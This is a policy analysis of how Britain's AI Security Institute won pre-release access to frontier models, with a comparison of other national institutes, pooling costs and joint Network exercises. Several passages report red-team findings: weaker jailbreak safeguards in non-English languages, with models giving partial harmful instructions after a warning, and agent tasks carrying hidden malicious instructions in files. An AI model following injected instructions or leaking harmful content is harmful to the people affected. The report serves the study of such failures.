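Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and has been in the King's Cross district since 2016. *Один з провідних світових ШІ центрів виник в Лондоні* (Сизов, 2026) lists OpenAI and Meta among its neighbours there, with Anthropic a little further away.

Much of London's cluster of AI companies is too recent to explain how the institute began. *AI firms double London office space as tech boom fuels property demand* (Koopman, 2026) reports that AI companies took more than 700,000 square feet of London offices in the first half of 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. By then the institute had tested more than 30 models.

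The United States hosts nearly all the leading developers, so its government probably has easier access to them. But Congress gives the US centre only about a ninth of the British budget. Canada and France each have a developer, Cohere and Mistral, but their institutes are not known to have tested any unreleased American models. *Cohere triples its London base to cash in on Britain's sovereign AI* (Young, 2026) reports that Cohere is tripling its London office.

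A London office did not guarantee British access either. Anthropic was expanding in the city in June 2026 but left the UK institute out of its tests of Mythos 5.1 that September. In 2024 the institute had announced an office in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters, apparently because being near the developers' British staff was not enough.

Having AI companies nearby helped the institute recruit, since some of its leaders had run teams at Google DeepMind, but had little to do with its access. The companies also compete with the institute for staff. Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, reports that the American companies' expansion is squeezing British start-ups, and an institute that pays most of its staff no more than £145,000 must feel the same pressure.

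### Three summits

The Bletchley Park summit was a diplomatic success for Britain. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The participants also backed an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, and a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing.

The Taskforce already had money, a chair and the first promises of access before the Bletchley summit, so the summit cannot explain how the institute got them. The testing agreement did not bring quick access to unreleased models either.

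South Korea co-hosted the next summit with Britain in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments there, and governments agreed to set up the Network. According to CFG, participants also agreed to develop shared thresholds for "severe risks" from frontier models, which they were due to confirm in Paris. These promises concerned how companies would manage their own models and did not give the South Korean institute, which opened six months later, the right to test any of them.

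At the Paris summit in February 2025, France emphasized investment much more. The final declaration contained no risk thresholds, and both the United States and Britain refused to sign it. The summit therefore did little to help France with testing, though France had other aims.

Hosting a summit was neither necessary nor sufficient for access to unreleased models. South Korea and France both hosted summits and have no known tests of such models. The US centre got its first testing agreements without its government having hosted one. Hosting did help Britain in other ways, by giving the Taskforce a deadline for its first demonstrations and making Britain an obvious country for other governments to ask for advice.

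Britain also had a research team by the time of its summit. France and South Korea hosted their summits before they had research teams, so they had less to offer a company willing to cooperate.

### A prime minister's backing and early money

The Taskforce had its £100 million two months before Ian Hogarth became chair, so he could promise researchers that the work would go ahead. The prime minister's support also helped him get decisions from the rest of government. CFG says Sunak's strong support allowed the institute to move so quickly.

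Other institutes had powerful sponsors too. Joe Biden ordered the creation of the US centre, and Fumio Kishida did the same in Japan, but neither order brought much money at first. A British prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons can usually get a budget through Parliament, while an American president has to persuade Congress.

Japan provides the best evidence on sponsorship because we can compare the same institute before and after it had a leader's backing. The institute's budget grew 23-fold once Sanae Takaichi wanted one of British size. No country in the comparison has given its institute money on that scale without a leader who wanted it.

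A leader's backing was probably necessary, but it helped mainly by bringing money and exemptions from the usual rules. The institute also needed later leaders to find their own reasons for keeping it. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the Labour government tied the institute to its plans for economic growth and national security, writing that "none of that is possible unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents".

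A team of more than 100 required a large budget, but some kinds of access to models did not. The US centre tested unreleased models in 2024 with $10 million a year, and the EU obtained access to Mythos 5 with an evaluation unit of about 36 people. Japan's new budget has not yet led to any known tests, but it is too recent to show that funding doesn't work. Canada's C$50 million was spread over five years and many projects, so it was too little to show whether funding works.

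### Pay and hiring rules

The EU AI Office had no hiring exemptions like Britain's, and it lost staff to the UK institute. It is a good comparison because both were trying to recruit the same kind of people at about the same time.

By CFG's count, Britain's Taskforce had recruited several well-known researchers within 81 days of the government naming its chair. After 104 days, the EU AI Office had neither a head for its safety unit nor a chief scientist. The US centre hired Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety within 74 days, but it still had only 12 to 30 staff that year.

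Some of the gap between London and Brussels may have other causes, such as the EU's citizenship rule or London's larger pool of frontier researchers. Britain also hired its first recruits before it had class approvals. But the EU, the United States and Japan all had trouble hiring under ordinary public pay rules, and no institute in the comparison has built a team as large as Britain's under those rules. Institutes probably needed some freedom from them to grow beyond a few dozen testers.

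### The security services and Washington

The UK institute works with GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*.

Other institutes have similar links. Australia's institute works with the country's signals intelligence agency, and a defence and security secretariat helps direct France's INESIA. Neither institute is known to have tested an unreleased frontier model. METR, a non-profit outside government, has tested such models, and the EU got Mythos 5 for a cybersecurity agency that is not an intelligence service. So the British links helped, especially with tests involving secret knowledge, but companies have also shared models with testers without such links.

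A close alliance with Washington was not enough to get access. Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea are all American allies, but none received Mythos for safety testing in April 2026. The export restrictions of that June covered all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites.

It is harder to say whether the alliance was necessary, because no country outside America's alliances is known to have tested an unreleased American model. Until 2026 Washington did not publicly object to British testing, so nobody could see how much the testing depended on its consent. The alliance may also have helped directly, since the UK institute ran both of its published pre-release tests of 2024 jointly with the US centre.

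### Being first

In 2023 the leading AI companies were facing calls for regulation, and few governments had anyone who could discuss the technical risks with them. Britain's institute had the prime minister's support and its testing was voluntary, so companies could work with a credible official body without needing a licence or risking a fine. This probably made them more willing to promise access to their models.

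The companies that praised the quality of the institute's work to CFG said that its being first was not why they chose it. This evidence is anecdotal, and the institute's quality is hard to separate from its early start, which gave it more time to become good.

Being first helped Britain mainly because it used the time to hire. The United States announced its institute in the same month as Britain and also got access. The EU obtained Mythos 5 almost three years later, so starting late does not rule out access. Japan was only three months behind Britain and got nothing comparable.

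Britain's early start is less of an advantage now. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. A new institute would have to give developers a reason to spend time on another round of tests.

### How much can one success prove?

These nine conditions could be present or absent in 512 combinations, and there are only ten institutes to compare. Britain had all nine. When a country lacks several of them, as Canada does, we cannot tell which one made the difference.

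The conditions also strengthened one another. Sunak's support brought money, which helped attract researchers, and good researchers gave companies more reason to share their models. Access to those models then made the jobs more attractive. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a cluster of think tanks and testing firms that grew up around the institute and the Bletchley summit, so the cluster is partly a result of the institute's success.

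The order of events is weak evidence that a capable team mattered more than companies' promises of access. Companies had made those promises by June 2023, but regular testing before release began only after the institute had hired more than 30 technical researchers. The April 2024 joint testing agreement with the United States could also explain the change.

Britain's success also depends partly on how we define success. Its institute set out to test frontier models, and we are judging it by those tests. If we judged institutes by their multilingual testing instead, a university centre and a multilingual population might look like the important conditions.

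Japan should soon provide better evidence about which conditions mattered. If its institute reaches the planned 100 staff and developers still don't share unreleased models with it, a shortage of money and people was not the main obstacle. If developers do share them, Britain's location and early start will look less important.

### What a government can decide for itself

Several of the conditions with the best evidence are ones that a government can create.

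| Condition | Role in Britain's success | Can another government create it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled researchers | Necessary, but several countries had enough | Partly, through visas and universities |
| Developers nearby | Helpful for hiring; mostly incidental to access | No |
| Hosting a summit | Helpful for diplomacy | Yes, but not the first one |
| A leader's backing | Probably necessary | Yes |
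| Early, large funding | Necessary for a large team | Yes |
| Hiring exemptions | Probably necessary beyond a few dozen testers | Yes, sometimes by changing the law |
| Intelligence ties | Helpful | Yes, if its services have the expertise |
| Alliance with Washington | Helpful; American consent is now close to necessary | No |
| Being first | Helpful | No |

A government can also copy the institute's narrow mandate. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government told it to focus on the most advanced AI and to inform policy and regulation.

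The access dispute of 2026 shows that much remains outside even Britain's control. That September the UK institute still had its staff, budget, pay rules and links to the intelligence services. Bloomberg, as cited by Stan, described it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Andy Burnham even met Donald Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before news of the White House's request came out.

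This is the closest thing to an experiment in the institute's history, because one condition changed while most of the others stayed the same. The comparison is imperfect because the accident during British testing in July had also changed the situation, and Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks before the request became public. Still, a request with no legal force from one White House office was enough to put the British arrangement in doubt.

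Britain did not fully control the recovery either, because the decision was up to the US government, whose policy was already changing. Two days before the reported reversal, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. The Reuters report in The Straits Times interpreted the reversal as a softening of the American position on international safety work. A later administration could harden that position again.

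The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Unless American officials explain the terms privately, the UK institute cannot know how long a US review may delay its own.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute protect itself by doing more work that does not depend on early access. For example, it could help set the standards that British firms must meet before testing AI used in critical infrastructure, or study how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Britain can fund that work without asking Washington, but ministers would not learn from it what the next unreleased American model can do.

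## Building a national institute or pooling capacity with other states

A country that can't match the UK institute's budget can build a small institute of its own, share the work with other countries, or do both. A national institute answers to the country's own ministers, who can choose what it tests and keep the results secret. The country also gains experts who can explain those results in a crisis. But much of the cost doesn't depend on a country's size, since designing a test of a model's hacking ability takes about the same work whether one government uses it or five.

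Countries can spread such costs by pooling, and they have tried it to different depths.

| Form of pooling | Example | What each member still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tools | Inspect, the British evaluation software | Evaluators, computing power, access to models |
| Shared methods | The Network's guide to automated evaluation | Evaluators, computing power, access to models |
| Joint tests | The Network's exercises; British and American tests | Some evaluators, and often a model to test |
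| Division of labour | Parts of the joint tests | One speciality, and trust in the partners' work |
| A common institute | None for frontier testing alone; the EU AI Office comes closest | A share of the money and a small team at home |

### Shared software and shared methods

The UK institute released Inspect for free in April 2024 and added dozens of ready-made tests that November. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Singapore has its own system, Moonshot, and used it for its share of the joint tests.

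More recent British tools reduce the resources needed for testing. The AI Security Institute lists optstop, which ends a test once the result is precise enough, and Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an agent did over a long run. A new institute with these tools can start work much sooner, but it still needs people to run them and a model worth testing.

Shared methods have come mainly through the Network. Ten countries and the EU endorsed such cooperation in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They said it "may include" joint evaluations, shared technical resources and information about models "as appropriate", so the statement did not commit anyone to sharing anything specific. Germany and Italy signed it but were not among the Network's first members. Kenya, which had not signed, took the remaining place,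 according to CSIS.

The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists three priorities: synthetic content, tests of foundation models, and risk assessments for advanced AI. A year later, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network dropped "safety" from its name and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a new focus on the science of measurement.

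In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for outside evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose a test, draw out a model's full ability, keep proper records and make results comparable. France's INESIA added that evaluators with little money should first ask what decision a test will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something.

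The guide took 20 months from the first meeting, which is slow for a field where the leading models change several times a year. It also covers only automated tests. The members plan to turn to AI agents next.

### What the joint tests found

The Network had published three joint tests by October 2026, the last of them from July 2025.

| Exercise | Models tested | Languages | Who ran the models |
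|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one of the tests | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| Safeguards in different languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | 10 | Singapore, with repeat tests by Japan and Australia |
| AI agents, July 2025 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for cyberattacks | 9 for fraud and data leaks | Singapore, France and South Korea; Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office for cyberattacks |

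In the pilot, Meta's Llama model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The multilingual exercise, which Singapore led with Japan, tested whether safeguards also weaken outside English. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards in other languages were slightly weaker, usually within 10% to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In Cantonese, Malay, Kiswahili and some other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

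Most of these results come from a single run, and few people checked the answers in each language. Still, no member could easily have produced them alone, because no institute employs native speakers of all ten languages. Britain also led cyber tests in the same exercise.

In the agent exercise, the testers gave models simulated tools such as email and bank transfers. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. The best pass rates in the multilingual exercise were around 99%, though the two exercises used different models and tasks.

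A low pass rate does not always mean a model is dangerous, because models also failed if they refused a harmless task or couldn't complete it. A model can also seem safer than it is. Canada's team found that hidden malicious instructions often worked less well in Farsi than in English, but the models seemed to be worse at using the tools in Farsi, not more cautious. The team therefore expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

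The exercise also tested whether language models can grade other models' behaviour. The two models used as judges disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually too lenient, so an institute that relied on them to save money would miss some unsafe behaviour.

### Who did the work

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each of the ten members did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Others translated prompts, graded answers or analysed results. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise.

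In 2025 Kenya went from grading answers in Kiswahili in one exercise to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation in a later one, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in this way doesn't enable a country to test models on its own. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

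Canada's similar position suggests that money is not the whole explanation. Canada may have preferred the language work, and the published reports may leave out some of what the smaller contributors did. Dividing the work is also meant to save each member from doing all of it. But if the lead institute loses interest, a member that has only translated prompts can't carry on without it. The United States took no part in the agent exercise, and the Network has published no joint test since.

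### Britain and the United States

In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed on joint tests, shared access to models and exchanges of staff, which went further than anything in the Network. That year they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The Network's exercises used models that were already public, at least where the reports name them.

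The two institutes still work together. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American models in cyber capability.

Two governments that test the same unreleased model can check each other's results and split the work. But when Britain and the United States did this, each already had its own arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI and could run the tests. Other bilateral agreements have been more modest. Britain's first, signed with the French research institute Inria in February 2024, covered research, and its later ones with Canada, Australia and Germany mostly cover research, methods and information.

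### What £6 million a year buys

Canada and Singapore each have a nominal budget of about £5 million to £6 million a year. How much testing that could buy depends on the price of a thorough test, since the UK institute showed in July 2026 that cheap tests can mislead.

AI agents read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually limit how many an agent may use on a task. In the 2025 agent exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office doubled the limit on cyber tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million but saw almost no extra successes. They warned that more capable models might behave differently.

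Newer models can do harder tasks when they are allowed more tokens. In the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, agents needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks in the British cyber tests, and some of those tasks took 50 million. With a limit of 2.5 million, the leading models could reliably do tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million, that rose to about 14 hours. No model finished the institute's 20-hour simulated network attack with less than 30 million tokens. An institute with little money that used free software and a low token limit could therefore report that a dangerous model was fairly harmless.

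The following estimate compares one institute that has £6 million a year with a pool of five countries that each pay in £6 million. It rests on these assumptions:

- An evaluator costs £150,000 a year in pay, pension and equipment, and spends half the year testing models and half building tests.
- Each model takes one person-year of testing.
- A test covers four areas, each as large as the 78 British cyber tasks, with ten attempts at every task.
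- A million tokens cost £2 on average.

At those prices, the computing for one model costs about £16,000 with the old limit and £312,000 with a limit of 50 million tokens.

| | One institute | Pool of five |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £6m | £30m |
| Laboratory, support staff and administration | £2.5m | £5m |
| Small teams in the members' capitals | None | £5m |
| Evaluators | 16 (£2.4m) | 80 (£12m) |
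| Left for computing | £1.1m | £8m |
| Models tested a year, old limit | 8 | 40 |
| Models tested a year, high limit | 3 | 25 |

Five separate institutes would also employ 80 evaluators in total, but they would probably all test the same three models, while each member of the pool would get results on 25. The pool might not need to test that many, since the UK institute tested just over 30 in its first two years. The pool could instead spend some of its money on uplift studies with human volunteers, which a single institute could hardly afford.

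If tokens cost twice as much as assumed, the single institute could test one model thoroughly and the pool could test 12. The estimate of computing costs is probably too high for some subjects, because agents often finish early and the AI Security Institute found that extra tokens help little where a model can't check its own work. International bodies can be expensive to run. If the laboratory and administration cost the pool £10 million instead of £5 million, it could test only nine models, still three times as many as a single institute could.

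### Can partners share what matters most?

The estimate assumes that developers would give the pool their models, which is the hardest condition to meet. A company's agreement to let one government test an unreleased model does not allow that government to share it with other states.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* sorts information by how much damage a leak could do. Britain and the United States should share testing standards, software, definitions of AI incidents and lessons about running an institute with the whole Network. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed methods and results for models already on the market. By default they should withhold access to unreleased models and any pre-release test results, although they might share these with a close ally.

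The Network has largely followed this division. It shares software and methods, and in 2026 the Canadian institute advised evaluators to explain their tests fully but withhold the most dangerous material, such as test questions about chemical or biological weapons. The division makes sense for ten separate institutes, because each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and a company that suffers a leak may stop cooperating.

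Five states that pooled their capacity in a common institute would share one laboratory, one set of security rules and one agreement with each developer. Developers might prefer giving a model to one institute over handling five requests for the same tests. But they would have to trust all five governments, any of which might pass on what it learned to a domestic competitor.

Classified results are harder to share. Canada and Australia can receive some secret material from Britain through the Five Eyes alliance, but Singapore, Japan and Kenya are not members. A pool that included them might have to leave weapons-related tests to national teams, or give some members only a summary of the results.

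The members also want different things from cooperation. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST said the US centre takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Britain's announcement of the new name emphasised public trust. The EU AI Office can fine the companies whose models it tests. Governments with such different aims can agree much more easily on how to measure a model than on what to do about a bad result.

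Even close partners can't share a model if the US government objects. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that when the government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company suspended both for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. An institute with staff from five countries would have lost access too. In September, a White House request alone disrupted Britain's access.

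Pooling would also make it more likely that every country misses the same danger. The UK institute's finding about token limits is a good reason for at least two teams to test the most capable models separately, which a group of countries could afford more easily than one small country.

### Proposals for joint bodies

CFG wanted a scientific body to take over the AI Office's safety research. This body could be a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, and it might attract researchers who don't want to work for a regulator. But the AI Office has since built up an evaluation unit and begun to enforce the law, so a new body would now compete with the office for the same few specialists.

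Later proposals include countries outside the EU, and most are about building AI together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers", meaning countries other than the United States and China, combine computing power, researchers and data to develop frontier models. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries. If the plan succeeded, the partners could examine their own model at every stage without asking an American company.

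Cost is an obvious objection to developing advanced AI jointly. The Paris Peace Forum's *A blueprint for multinational advanced AI development* counts on planned European computing centres worth more than €20 billion and says that keeping up would probably take significantly more. The partners would still need to know what American models can do, because attackers can use those too. The blueprint argues that the "window is closing" and that latecomers could remain dependent permanently. A government might accept that as a reason to build a joint AI industry, but a testing institute would cost a tiny fraction as much.

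Taylor and Tan's *AI Multilateralism* comes closer to a shared testing body. It proposes that a small group of middle powers jointly own AI infrastructure, including the means to evaluate models, and build it up over 36 months. One suggested pilot is biosecurity monitoring. Starting with a single subject would let the partners find out whether they can share staff and secrets before they pay for a whole institute.

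BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026) reports that AI experts at an event in Canada in June 2026 called for a coalition of middle powers to set safety rules. One policy advocate said that some people at the leading American companies wanted this too, because they did not trust their own government to act in good faith. Another speaker thought that middle powers still lacked the necessary leverage and could gain it through a coalition, whereas Washington can already halt a model's release. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind wanted the United States to lead a coalition instead, and Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly agreed that it could.

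American control over access to models would be a serious problem for a coalition that wanted to test them as well as set rules. A coalition led by the United States could solve this problem, but the United States would then decide what its partners could test.

Some useful work doesn't require access to companies' models. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes a centre of about 14 scholars who would study, for example, whether companies' safety rules change what they do and, after an accident, what went wrong. The centre would cost about $12 million (£9 million) a year, which is more than Canada or Singapore spends on its institute, even though the centre would not test models.

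### Which countries should pool?

Britain and the United States have the least reason to move their testing into a joint institute. They already have access to the AI models, and their most valuable tests use secret information. They gain more from checking each other's results and letting other countries use their testing tools.

Germany and Japan can afford a serious national team and have large economies to protect, so they would do well to build one. They could save time by starting with British software, and they could share the cost of new tests. Japan could also continue to work with Singapore and South Korea on Asian languages, since none of them would need an unreleased American model for that work.

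Canada, Australia and Singapore are the best candidates to pool capacity. Each spends enough to employ a small group of evaluators, but too little to test several frontier models a year thoroughly. A new institute would take years to set up, so they could begin by paying the UK institute to host their staff. Those staff would learn by working on real tests, if the developers agreed to give them access. Canada and Australia would find this easier than Singapore because they already share intelligence with Britain. All three would still need a few specialists at home to apply the results to their own hospitals and banks.

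The EU's AI Office already does much of what a pool would do for a small member state such as Ireland. A handful of people in the national cybersecurity agency could follow the Office's work and test systems that matter locally. New Zealand has no such office to rely on, but it could join Australia's institute and share secret findings through the Five Eyes.

Kenya has the most to gain from the Network but the weakest position in it. It can already get local kinds of fraud included in an international test. If it had its own computing budget and direct access to the models, it could repeat that test when a new model comes out, instead of waiting for Singapore to organise another exercise.
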